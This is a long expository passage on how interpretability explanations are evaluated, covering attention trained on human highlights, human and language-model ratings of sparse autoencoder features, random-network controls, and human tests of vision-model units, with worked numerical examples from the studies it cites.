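Researchers can also use highlights to change the model. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, worked on sentences that express how one party regards or affects another, such as "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". Their LSTM put its attention on "Medicare" instead of "hurt". They added a penalty for differing from the annotators:

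loss = classification loss + 0.3 × KL(A‖Â)

A spreads its weight equally over the highlighted words, and Â is the model's attention. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when A and Â are identical. In the five-word example, A gives 0.5 each to "plot" and "terrible", so the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.57. If training raised both of the model's weights to 0.45, the divergence would fall to 0.11.

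Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness separately. For faithfulness, they masked one word at a time to find the word that most affected the model's confidence, then looked up its rank in the attention map. They used the GFBF dataset, which covers whether one thing is good or bad for another, and the MPQA dataset, which covers opinions in the news.

| Measure | GFBF | MPQA |
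|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 80.4% → 88.7% | 62.4% → 68.7% |
| Plausibility | Rank of the highlighted word: 8.0 → 1.6 | Crowd workers preferred the new map in 34.7% of judgements and the old one in 18.0% |
| Faithfulness | Rank of the most influential word: 8.5 → 2.0 | Rank of the most influential word after training: 17.0 |

Every measure improved on GFBF, where the faithfulness figures are for correct predictions. On MPQA, the model became more accurate and its attention maps more convincing, but 69% of the attention lay on words ranked above the most influential one, compared with an average of 50% for a random map.

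Zhong and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the highlights were different. Highlights averaged fewer than two words on GFBF, often just a verb like "hurt". On MPQA they averaged more than four and included words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". So training on highlights can make attention faithful when a single word is enough for both people and the model to determine the answer, but there is little reason to expect this in other cases.

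Training attention on highlights does not always improve accuracy either. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, found that it made attention more plausible on three datasets but lowered classification performance on e-SNLI. They attribute the drop to the instructions, which told annotators not to highlight words that the two sentences share. A model may need those words even though a person can take them for granted. In clinical coding, Li, Schlegel and colleagues trained attention on Gemini's highlights. The F1 score for matching the professionals' tokens rose from 9.5% to 10.6%, while coding performance barely changed.

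### Whose reasons the highlights record

Using human highlights to evaluate or train a model's explanations assumes that people and the model have the same reasons for an answer. But description matching, the word-similarity heuristic and Gemini all did well by human standards without any access to the model. If the hospital replaced its coding model with a different one, all three would still highlight the same passages.

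The assumption also fails predictably when a model has learned a shortcut. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot point out that in the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, words about animals and the outdoors are much more common when one sentence implies the other. A model can use this pattern to predict implication without comparing the sentences. A faithful map of that model would highlight "dog" or "outside" and score badly, as the heatmap on the full stop did.

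Beckh and colleagues found a clinical version of this problem. Their models sometimes highlighted a drug, such as "acyclovir" for shingles, as well as the disease. The researchers doubt that a drug should count as evidence, since doctors can prescribe it for other conditions. The professionals who annotated the notes for Li, Schlegel and colleagues did count medications. Highlighting a drug could therefore raise the same map's score on one dataset and lower it on the other.

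Professional coders working on the same notes may mark different words. In the dataset that Beckh and colleagues analysed, one team marked just enough evidence to justify each code and another marked all of it. The first team's marks should fall within the second's, but they were a strict subset for only 55 of 331 codes that both teams assigned. That count may exclude cases where the marks were identical.

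### Evidence for the code instead of the model

However, expert ratings and highlights measure nearly the right thing when the explanation is for a coder reviewing a suggested code. Like the moderator who only wants to know whether a film review is negative, the coder needs the passage that mentions the disease, whether or not the model relied on it. Mullenbach and colleagues want supporting text even for codes that people assigned by hand, where there is no model to explain. For this purpose, Gemini's passages may be more useful than a faithful attention map.

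Li, Schlegel and colleagues also tested a design that brings the two aims closer together. They trained a network to label passages with codes, so that the codes it assigns come from the passages it marks. Its F1 score for exact matches with the professionals' passages was 26.5%, compared with 4.1% for the attention of a standard coding model. Coding performance fell from 61.1% to 53.5% (F1 averaged over codes), which is a serious drop if the codes determine what a hospital gets paid.

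The reply is strongest when the suggested code is correct. When the code is wrong, a search for supporting text may still return something that looks relevant, and a hurried coder may accept the code. Seeing that the model relied on a drug name could reveal the mistake. Beckh and colleagues note that their evaluation leaves out wrongly suggested codes, because the dataset contains no evidence for them. Kim, Deng and colleagues did not test whether coders who see the snippets work faster or make fewer mistakes than coders working alone.

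## Rating the features found inside language models

The words people highlight in a text can serve as a standard because people know which words justify a diagnosis or a verdict on a film. But nobody knows in advance what the numbers inside a language model represent, so people can't highlight the relevant ones. Researchers have to find candidate features first and then ask whether people can make sense of them.

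Neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's representation, are the obvious candidates for features, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This may be because the model represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons, which can work as long as few patterns occur at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to recover those combinations.

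### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Let x be the model's representation of one token (a word or part of a word) at some layer. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Training minimises

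‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of x. The second penalises the total activation, so that only a few features fire on each token. All directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

Suppose x lies 3 units along one feature's direction and 4 units along another at right angles to it. Together they reconstruct x perfectly with a total activation of 7, while a single feature pointing at x would need an activation of only 5. The penalty on total activation therefore favours a dedicated feature for any combination that occurs often.

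The penalty also makes activations too small. If one feature has to reconstruct the number 1 and λ is 1, an activation of 1 gives a loss of 0 + 1 = 1 (squared error plus penalty), while an activation of 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a gated design, which uses one calculation to determine whether a feature fires and another to determine how strongly, and penalises only the first.

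Nothing in an autoencoder's training rewards features that people understand, so a good rating is more informative here than it was for R3, which chose image prototypes for their high predicted ratings. Human judgement did play some part, though. Bricken and colleagues had no single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and they based their choices partly on whether the features looked interpretable.

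### What the raters saw

A rater usually sees a set of texts with each token coloured by how strongly the feature activates on it. Often the rater also sees a list of the tokens the feature promotes, meaning those it makes the model more likely to predict next. For one feature in Bricken and colleagues' model, the texts are in Arabic script and the promoted tokens are mostly Arabic characters or pieces of them.

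The choice of texts matters a great deal. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which this feature fires strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fires. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would think it responded to nothing else. Neurons that respond to a mixture of things can look just as tidy at the top of their range. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each feature's range into 11 equal bands, drew examples from across the range and scored the bands separately, using this rubric:

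| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in their own interpretation | 0–3 |
| Whether the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Whether the promoted words fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted words don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth item doesn't apply when all the promoted words fit. The rater scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for bands from features and 0 for bands from neurons, which means the rater usually could not form any hypothesis about a neuron.

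That is a very large difference, but the ratings came from one person, an author of the paper who had helped write the rubric. The study also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired, and hardly any of the rarest ones were interpretable. Six of the 14 points depend on how confident and specific the rater's interpretation is, so a neat but wrong interpretation could also earn them. The points for promoted words are better evidence about the model, because the autoencoder's training did not use the model's output.

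Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from more people for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Pythia-70M, a small open language model with several layers. Raters wrote a description of each feature or neuron and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Some of the features and neurons were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks.

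| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on choosing a singular or plural verb | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on telling professions apart | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features that mattered most for a task were easier to interpret than random ones, whereas a neuron's importance made little difference to how easy it was to interpret. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use features to explain a particular behaviour. But the advantage may be smaller for behaviour that is harder to name than grammatical number or professions, which people already have words for.

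Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, but the raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from a Slack channel. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have disagreed more. They also noticed that raters often described a feature by its subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. A rater can therefore give a feature a high score while misunderstanding it, and the score alone won't reveal the mistake.

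### Comparing one autoencoder with another

Raters in these studies clearly found features more interpretable than neurons, but ratings have been much less helpful for choosing between types of autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five raters judge 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven judge 192 from Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Half the features came from gated autoencoders and half from ordinary ones, and raters saw them in random order without labels. They tried to explain each feature, especially its strongest examples, and then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

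Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The scale counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. The p-value was .060, so the study didn't establish that gated features are more interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that gated features are at least comparable. Their stronger argument for the gated design is that it often needs only half as many active features for an equally good reconstruction.

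A third type, the JumpReLU autoencoder, learns a threshold for each feature. Five raters judged 405 features from 81 autoencoders, which were either JumpReLU, gated or of a type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Their scores were similar for all three types. These studies are small, and a three-point scale may hide real differences, such as how well a description fits a feature's weaker activations.

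### Replacing the raters with language models

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far more than people can rate. Bills and others had proposed using language models to describe and test neurons, and Bricken and colleagues adapted the method to features:

1. Claude, Anthropic's language model, sees texts in which a feature fires and writes a description of it.
2. Claude then sees the description and new texts, without the true activations, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token.
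3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

For each feature, they used 60 texts of nine tokens, which gives 540 predictions. The correlation was Spearman's, which compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. Suppose the description is "words that condemn a film" and there are five tokens:

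| Token | True activation | Prediction | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 9 (rank 1) | 8 (rank 2) | 1 |
| terrible | 7 (rank 2) | 9 (rank 1) | 1 |
| dull | 4 (rank 3) | 3 (rank 3) | 0 |
| long | 1 (rank 4) | 0 (rank 5) | 1 |
| film | 0 (rank 5) | 2 (rank 4) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, there would be no ranking to compare, and the feature would score 0.

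Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons, in agreement with the human rater. It also used the descriptions to judge whether a feature or neuron promoted a given word, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

This score differs from an interpretability rating because the predictions have right answers. Scoring this way is a kind of forward simulation in which the language model predicts a feature's activation instead of the whole model's output. A description that sounds convincing will score badly if the feature fires on something else.

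The choice of texts still affects the score. If a test mixes a feature's strongest examples with random texts, a vague description may be enough to tell the two apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore recomputed its scores on random fragments only, and concluded that its high scores did not come from the strongest examples. However, a feature that rarely fires may hardly appear in random fragments.

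Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use simpler tests. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to predict which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in the texts are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

### Do the automated judges agree with people?

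A description that helps a language model might not help a person. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked one automated judge against people. They sampled 128 features from each autoencoder. One language model described each feature from 15 texts, and another, GPT-5-mini, predicted whether the feature would fire on 15 new ones. GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time, but its correlation with them was only 0.74.

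Both figures can hold if features rarely fire in the test texts. Here is an invented set of 1,000 judgements that produces exactly these figures:

| | People predict it fires | People predict it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini predicts it fires | 41 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini predicts it doesn't | 13 | 932 |

They agree on 41 + 932 = 973 judgements, or 97.3%. For yes-or-no answers, the correlation is

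(41 × 932 − 14 × 13) / √(55 × 945 × 54 × 946) = 0.74

The numbers under the square root are the row and column totals. In this example, a program that always predicted "doesn't fire" would match people 94.6% of the time. People agree with only 41 of the 55 cases where GPT-5-mini predicts that the feature fires. Kappa falls for the same reason when nearly all ratings are in one category.

The two figures may also measure different things. If the correlation of 0.74 compares each feature's overall score instead of single judgements, it could be modest simply because most features have similar scores. Either way, 0.74 is a better guide than 97.3% to how far GPT-5-mini can stand in for people. Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5 as the judge, and its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which of the two models is the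 judge, although models from the same company may share mistakes.

### Descriptions with exceptions

A correct description of the texts in which a feature fires can still mislead readers about where it doesn't. The Arabic feature mostly fires on Arabic script, but in a random sample it failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic for "the", where another feature fired instead. Anyone using the Arabic feature to detect Arabic would miss those tokens.

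Raters who see only texts that activate a feature can't notice when it fails to fire on text it should detect. Automated tests may also miss these failures. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, so 30 random texts of nine tokens each would contain about 0.35 Arabic tokens on average. Those texts are therefore of little use for checking whether an Arabic-script feature fires whenever it should, though the texts that do activate the feature may include a few tokens it misses.

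The penalty on total activation causes some gaps. Jin and colleagues give the example of absorption, in which a feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead. In the earlier example, the penalty was 7 with two general features and 5 with one dedicated feature. If "starts with S" accounts for 3 of the 7 and the rest of "short" for 4, using the dedicated feature and leaving the general one off lowers the penalty by 2. In a related problem called splitting, a feature for mathematics breaks into separate ones for algebra, geometry and so on. Each of these may be easy to describe, so splitting doesn't necessarily lower the ratings, but it makes the general concept that the model uses harder to find.

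Jin and colleagues tried to reduce absorption and splitting by adding a penalty for pairs of features that point in similar directions and divide the same concept between them. Both problems decreased, while the automated interpretability score hardly changed. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature has exceptions, which matters to anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector.

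### Ratings and usefulness

Jin and colleagues' new autoencoders also did better than three of the four other types on both tests of editing a model. In one test, researchers switch off features to remove a misleading correlation, and in the other they try to change one thing without disturbing the rest. These results would have been hard to predict from interpretability scores. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that someone who wants to edit a model should test the editing directly.

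Human judgement can still be useful for deciding which features to edit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could rely on either. On balanced test data, its outputs matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

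A person then examined the features with the largest effect on the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the share of predictions that matched gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the final layer raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%, as good as the 93.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data. The person who removed the features had no balanced examples and did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem.

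This person first had to understand a feature and then decide separately whether the classifier should use it, whereas a rater gives only a single interpretability rating. A clear feature for gender is useful here because it exposes a bad reason for the classifier's predictions. The test data then showed whether the decision had worked, so no one had to approve of the features that remained.

### Matching features to concepts that people have labelled

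Researchers can compare features with labels that people have already given to the data, instead of asking people about the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used this method on image models rather than language models, because datasets of photographs come with detailed labels, such as the pattern on a bird's breast.

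For each label, the researchers searched for up to three features and counted the concept as present when at least one of them fired. The matching score is the F1 score between these results and the human labels. The researchers then edited photographs to change one thing at a time. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, a feature matched to "spotted" should switch on and one matched to "solid" should switch off. Each correct change earns 1 point, and the second score is the average over all the edited pairs.

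The two scores sometimes diverged. With one common type of autoencoder, matching on the bird photographs improved as the researchers added features, up to 2,048, but the score on edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, it is easier to find one that happens to correlate with a label without responding to the concept itself. Editing the photograph can reveal this, just as removing the grass from a photograph of a dog would reveal that a classifier was relying on the grass to recognise dogs.

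Klotz and colleagues also applied their scores to autoencoders with random weights. Both scores dropped clearly, and the one based on edited photographs fell to nearly zero. Three existing measures did not reliably separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and one even gave a higher score to the untrained autoencoder. However, like human highlights, labels record only what people noticed, so a feature that accurately tracks JPEG compression would get no credit.

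### Features in a random network

An untrained autoencoder is one possible control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a different control, training autoencoders on language models with random weights.

They compared several versions of each of a range of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the ordinary trained model, and another had its weights from before training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, but one of these kept the original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input). As a further control, they gave the trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

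Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, then tested the descriptions by fuzzing. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher score than an incorrectly marked one, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with fresh random numbers scored close to chance. The random networks did relatively worse at smaller model sizes.

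In an untrained network with random weights, one feature fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. This can happen without the network understanding the word, because the network turns the same token into similar numbers each time and the autoencoder can pick out that pattern. A description that mentions the word will then predict very well when the feature fires.

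The description is faithful, because the feature does fire on "trainers". But the high score doesn't show that the network had learned something about trainers. Heap and colleagues say that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network performs. They don't claim that trained models lack more interesting features, only that the average score doesn't show the difference.

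They looked for that difference by measuring how many tokens each feature responds to. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features became more abstract. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not show the same rise. Features that responded to many tokens were usually hard to describe in a random network, but some high-entropy features in the trained model scored well.

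Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Each would have an entropy near 0, although activating the right one requires recognising the subject of the text. Still, comparing scores among features with similar entropy would be more informative than averaging scores over all features.

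Bricken and colleagues had already run a random control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They also found many features for single words, but could not make much sense of the others. Their result is compatible with Heap and colleagues' because the gap between trained and random networks was larger for small models. For the same reason, a control on a small model can't be used to validate the scores of a larger one.

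To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change the feature and watch the output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed features at high values while the model wrote, and the text matched the features' interpretations. A feature that only reflected patterns in the data would not be expected to have these effects, because the autoencoder was trained without information about how the model used the feature. The features together recovered only 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, so raters had no features to judge for the other 21%.

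## Vision features: confidence compared with tested understanding

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers studying image models were already testing people's understanding of units with questions that had right and wrong answers. They also asked people how confident they were. Their results show how well people can judge their own understanding of a feature, which is much of what people do when they rate its interpretability.

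### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the test on GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. A unit here is one of the network's channels, which computes an activation at each position in an image. The researchers averaged these activations to get one number per photograph. In the main version, each question worked as follows:

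1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

Ten participants who knew this kind of network scored 92% when the references were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to push the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better. In a second experiment, people with no experience of such networks did about as well as experts.

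Some researchers define interpretability as accuracy on this test. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for many natural categories, and so uses human judgement to measure whether a unit is interpretable. This is practical, but it builds any flaw in the test into the definition.

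### Larger models were not easier to interpret

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on nine models with Mechanical Turk workers, collecting 30 answers for each of 84 units per model. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. There was some reason to expect larger models to do better, since a network with more units might not need to use one unit for several patterns.

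People scored around 80% with photographs for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. The researchers had decided that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and they found none that large.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, taking the strongly activating one from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. People could often recognise what activated a unit most, but knew much less about how it responded to other images.

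Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automated substitute, whose predictions correlate well with the human results. Because the substitute was validated against human scores, it may share any flaws in those scores.

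### Passing the test by elimination

A few participants in Borowski and colleagues' study had mentioned a shortcut. They could identify the new photograph that belonged with the weak references and choose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. In one example, the weak references clearly show that the unit does not detect corn, so participants can rule out the new photograph of corn. Saying what the strong references have in common is much harder.

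In a control experiment, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs provide little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both results are significantly above chance.

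These people were not simply guessing, because knowing what a unit does *not* respond to is still knowledge about the unit. But the shortcut helped more with one model than with the other, so the two models' raw scores are hard to compare.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
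| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the new baseline from the original score, which reverses the ranking. The last row of the table divides that difference by the distance from the baseline to 100%, as Cohen's kappa does, and the two models are then practically tied. The control therefore shows that a three-point lead on this test means very little, but it does not establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven models.

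### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Their earlier paper, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), had found that testing single units can hide differences between models, because some models mix more patterns in each unit than others.

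They took 559 varied photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier trained on the model's representation. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap of where it fired in each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, the masking method that PASTA's scorer was used to steer. Here, RISE used the feature's activation instead of a classifier's confidence.

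In the first task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. The researchers computed a RISE heatmap for that photograph and found the percentile p of the clicked pixel, which is the share of pixels with a value no higher than its own. They also found the percentile p_μ of the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ if p is below p_μ

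s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

If the mean is at percentile 0.6, a click at percentile 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875, and a click at percentile 0.3 scores 0.25. A click at the mean scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

Random clicking does not quite average 0.5, though. In this example, 60% of random clicks would fall below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 40% would score 0.75 on average, for an overall average of 0.45. More seriously, people don't click at random. Someone who has no idea what the feature represents will probably click on the main object, and many features fire there. Colin and colleagues do not report a control group that clicked without seeing an explanation, the same kind of gap they found in the older test, so it is unclear how much of a good score comes from this habit.

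In the second task, participants described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Two scores assess the descriptions:

- *Description match* measures how well a description fits the photographs. The researchers cut out the part of each of the nine photographs where the feature fired most strongly. CLIP, a model that relates images to text, then turned the description and the cut-outs into lists of numbers, and the score is their average cosine similarity. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score about 0.19. Colin and colleagues call this score "plausibility", but it assesses what the participant wrote, not how convincing the participant found the explanation.
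- *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a model that compares sentences.

### Results for six models

The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed their checks. They compared two supervised models, ViT-S and ViT-B, which learned from labelled images, with four foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B, while ViT-S is smaller. The click scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

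| Model | Click score | Description match | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on both tasks. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop effective features that do not correspond to anything people readily recognise.

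The set-up may also have favoured the supervised models. Both the photographs and the classification task that determined which features to test came from ImageNet. Supervised models usually learn from ImageNet's labels, so their most important features may match its categories especially well. A test on other kinds of images could show whether the gap persists.

### Where the right answers come from

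Both tasks are scored against answers produced by another method. RISE heatmaps determine which clicks count as correct, but they are themselves feature attributions, which can be wrong. Using the feature's activation at each position instead would not be a simple solution, because by a transformer's last layer the representation at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

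Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC. ViT-B stayed first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP remained in the last two places. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The gap between ViT-B and the two weakest models is therefore much better established than the gap between supervised and foundation models in general.

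CLIP is both the judge of the descriptions and one of the models under test. With CLIP as the judge, its own features had the best description match of the four foundation models. They dropped to second-last when the researchers used BLIP, a similar model, instead. The supervised models came out ahead with all seven judges the researchers tried, including CLIP and BLIP.

The judge sees only the photographs and the description, a deeper limitation that PASTA's scorer shares. If a feature responded to JPEG compression instead of the birds' heads in the photographs, neither the judge nor agreement between participants would reveal it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that description match is only a proxy, because there was no reliable way to check a description against an internal feature of the models they tested. Editing the photographs, as Klotz and colleagues did, would be a more direct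 check.

Existing automated measures of interpretability can disagree. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, computed several of them for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. One measured how similar the images that activate a feature are, and another how well a language model could predict the feature's activations from a description. These two measures did not correlate with each other.

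### What predicted the scores

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the six models that correlated with their scores:

| Property of the model | Click score | Description match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at classifying images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at labelling every pixel | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at telling which regions belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
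| Locality of the features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with people on broad similarities | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement with people on fine similarities | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

None of the correlations with task performance was significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated. Six models are too few to show this, because a correlation of −0.48 then has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, which is also compatible with a strong trade-off. The results are still evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically become much easier to interpret, as were those of the 2023 study, which used a different test.

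Locality is the degree to which a feature fires in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x is the heatmap, n is its number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of its values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, H is 0 if all four are equally strong, 0.59 if two are equally strong and the others are zero, and 1 if only one is active. It makes sense that concentrated features are easier to understand, because nine heatmaps that each mark a small spot give people a clear idea of what to compare.

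However, the researchers computed locality from RISE heatmaps, which also served as hints for the participants and as the answer key for their clicks. If RISE produces blurry heatmaps for one model, that model will get a low locality value, its participants will get worse hints, and their clicks will be scored against a less reliable key. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues had also tested whether units with concentrated or rare activations were easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relationship. Both findings can be right, since people can choose between whole images without knowing where a unit fires.

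Broad similarity covers judgements such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, while fine similarity covers differences within a category, such as between butterfly species. Only agreement on broad similarities predicted the scores, and on a second dataset the correlations were lower (0.6 to 0.71) and not significant. Because so many properties were tested on six models, these results are best treated as hypotheses. Comparing the two DINO models gives some support to the hypothesis about locality. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's.

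### Confidence and understanding

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score, at 71. They were almost as confident about ViT-B's features, but ViT-B's click score was 15 points higher.

The comparison is slightly indirect, because participants rated their confidence in their descriptions, not in their clicks. But DINOv2 also did badly on the descriptions, with the lowest agreement and the second-lowest match. It still scored below both supervised models with every alternative answer key. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, and warn that a model can seem more interpretable than it is.

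Confidence was badly wrong about DINOv2, though. The rank correlation between confidence and click score is 0.9 across the other five models but only 0.09 across all six. A researcher couldn't identify the exception from the confidence ratings alone, and one who chose the model that people felt they understood best would have picked DINOv2.

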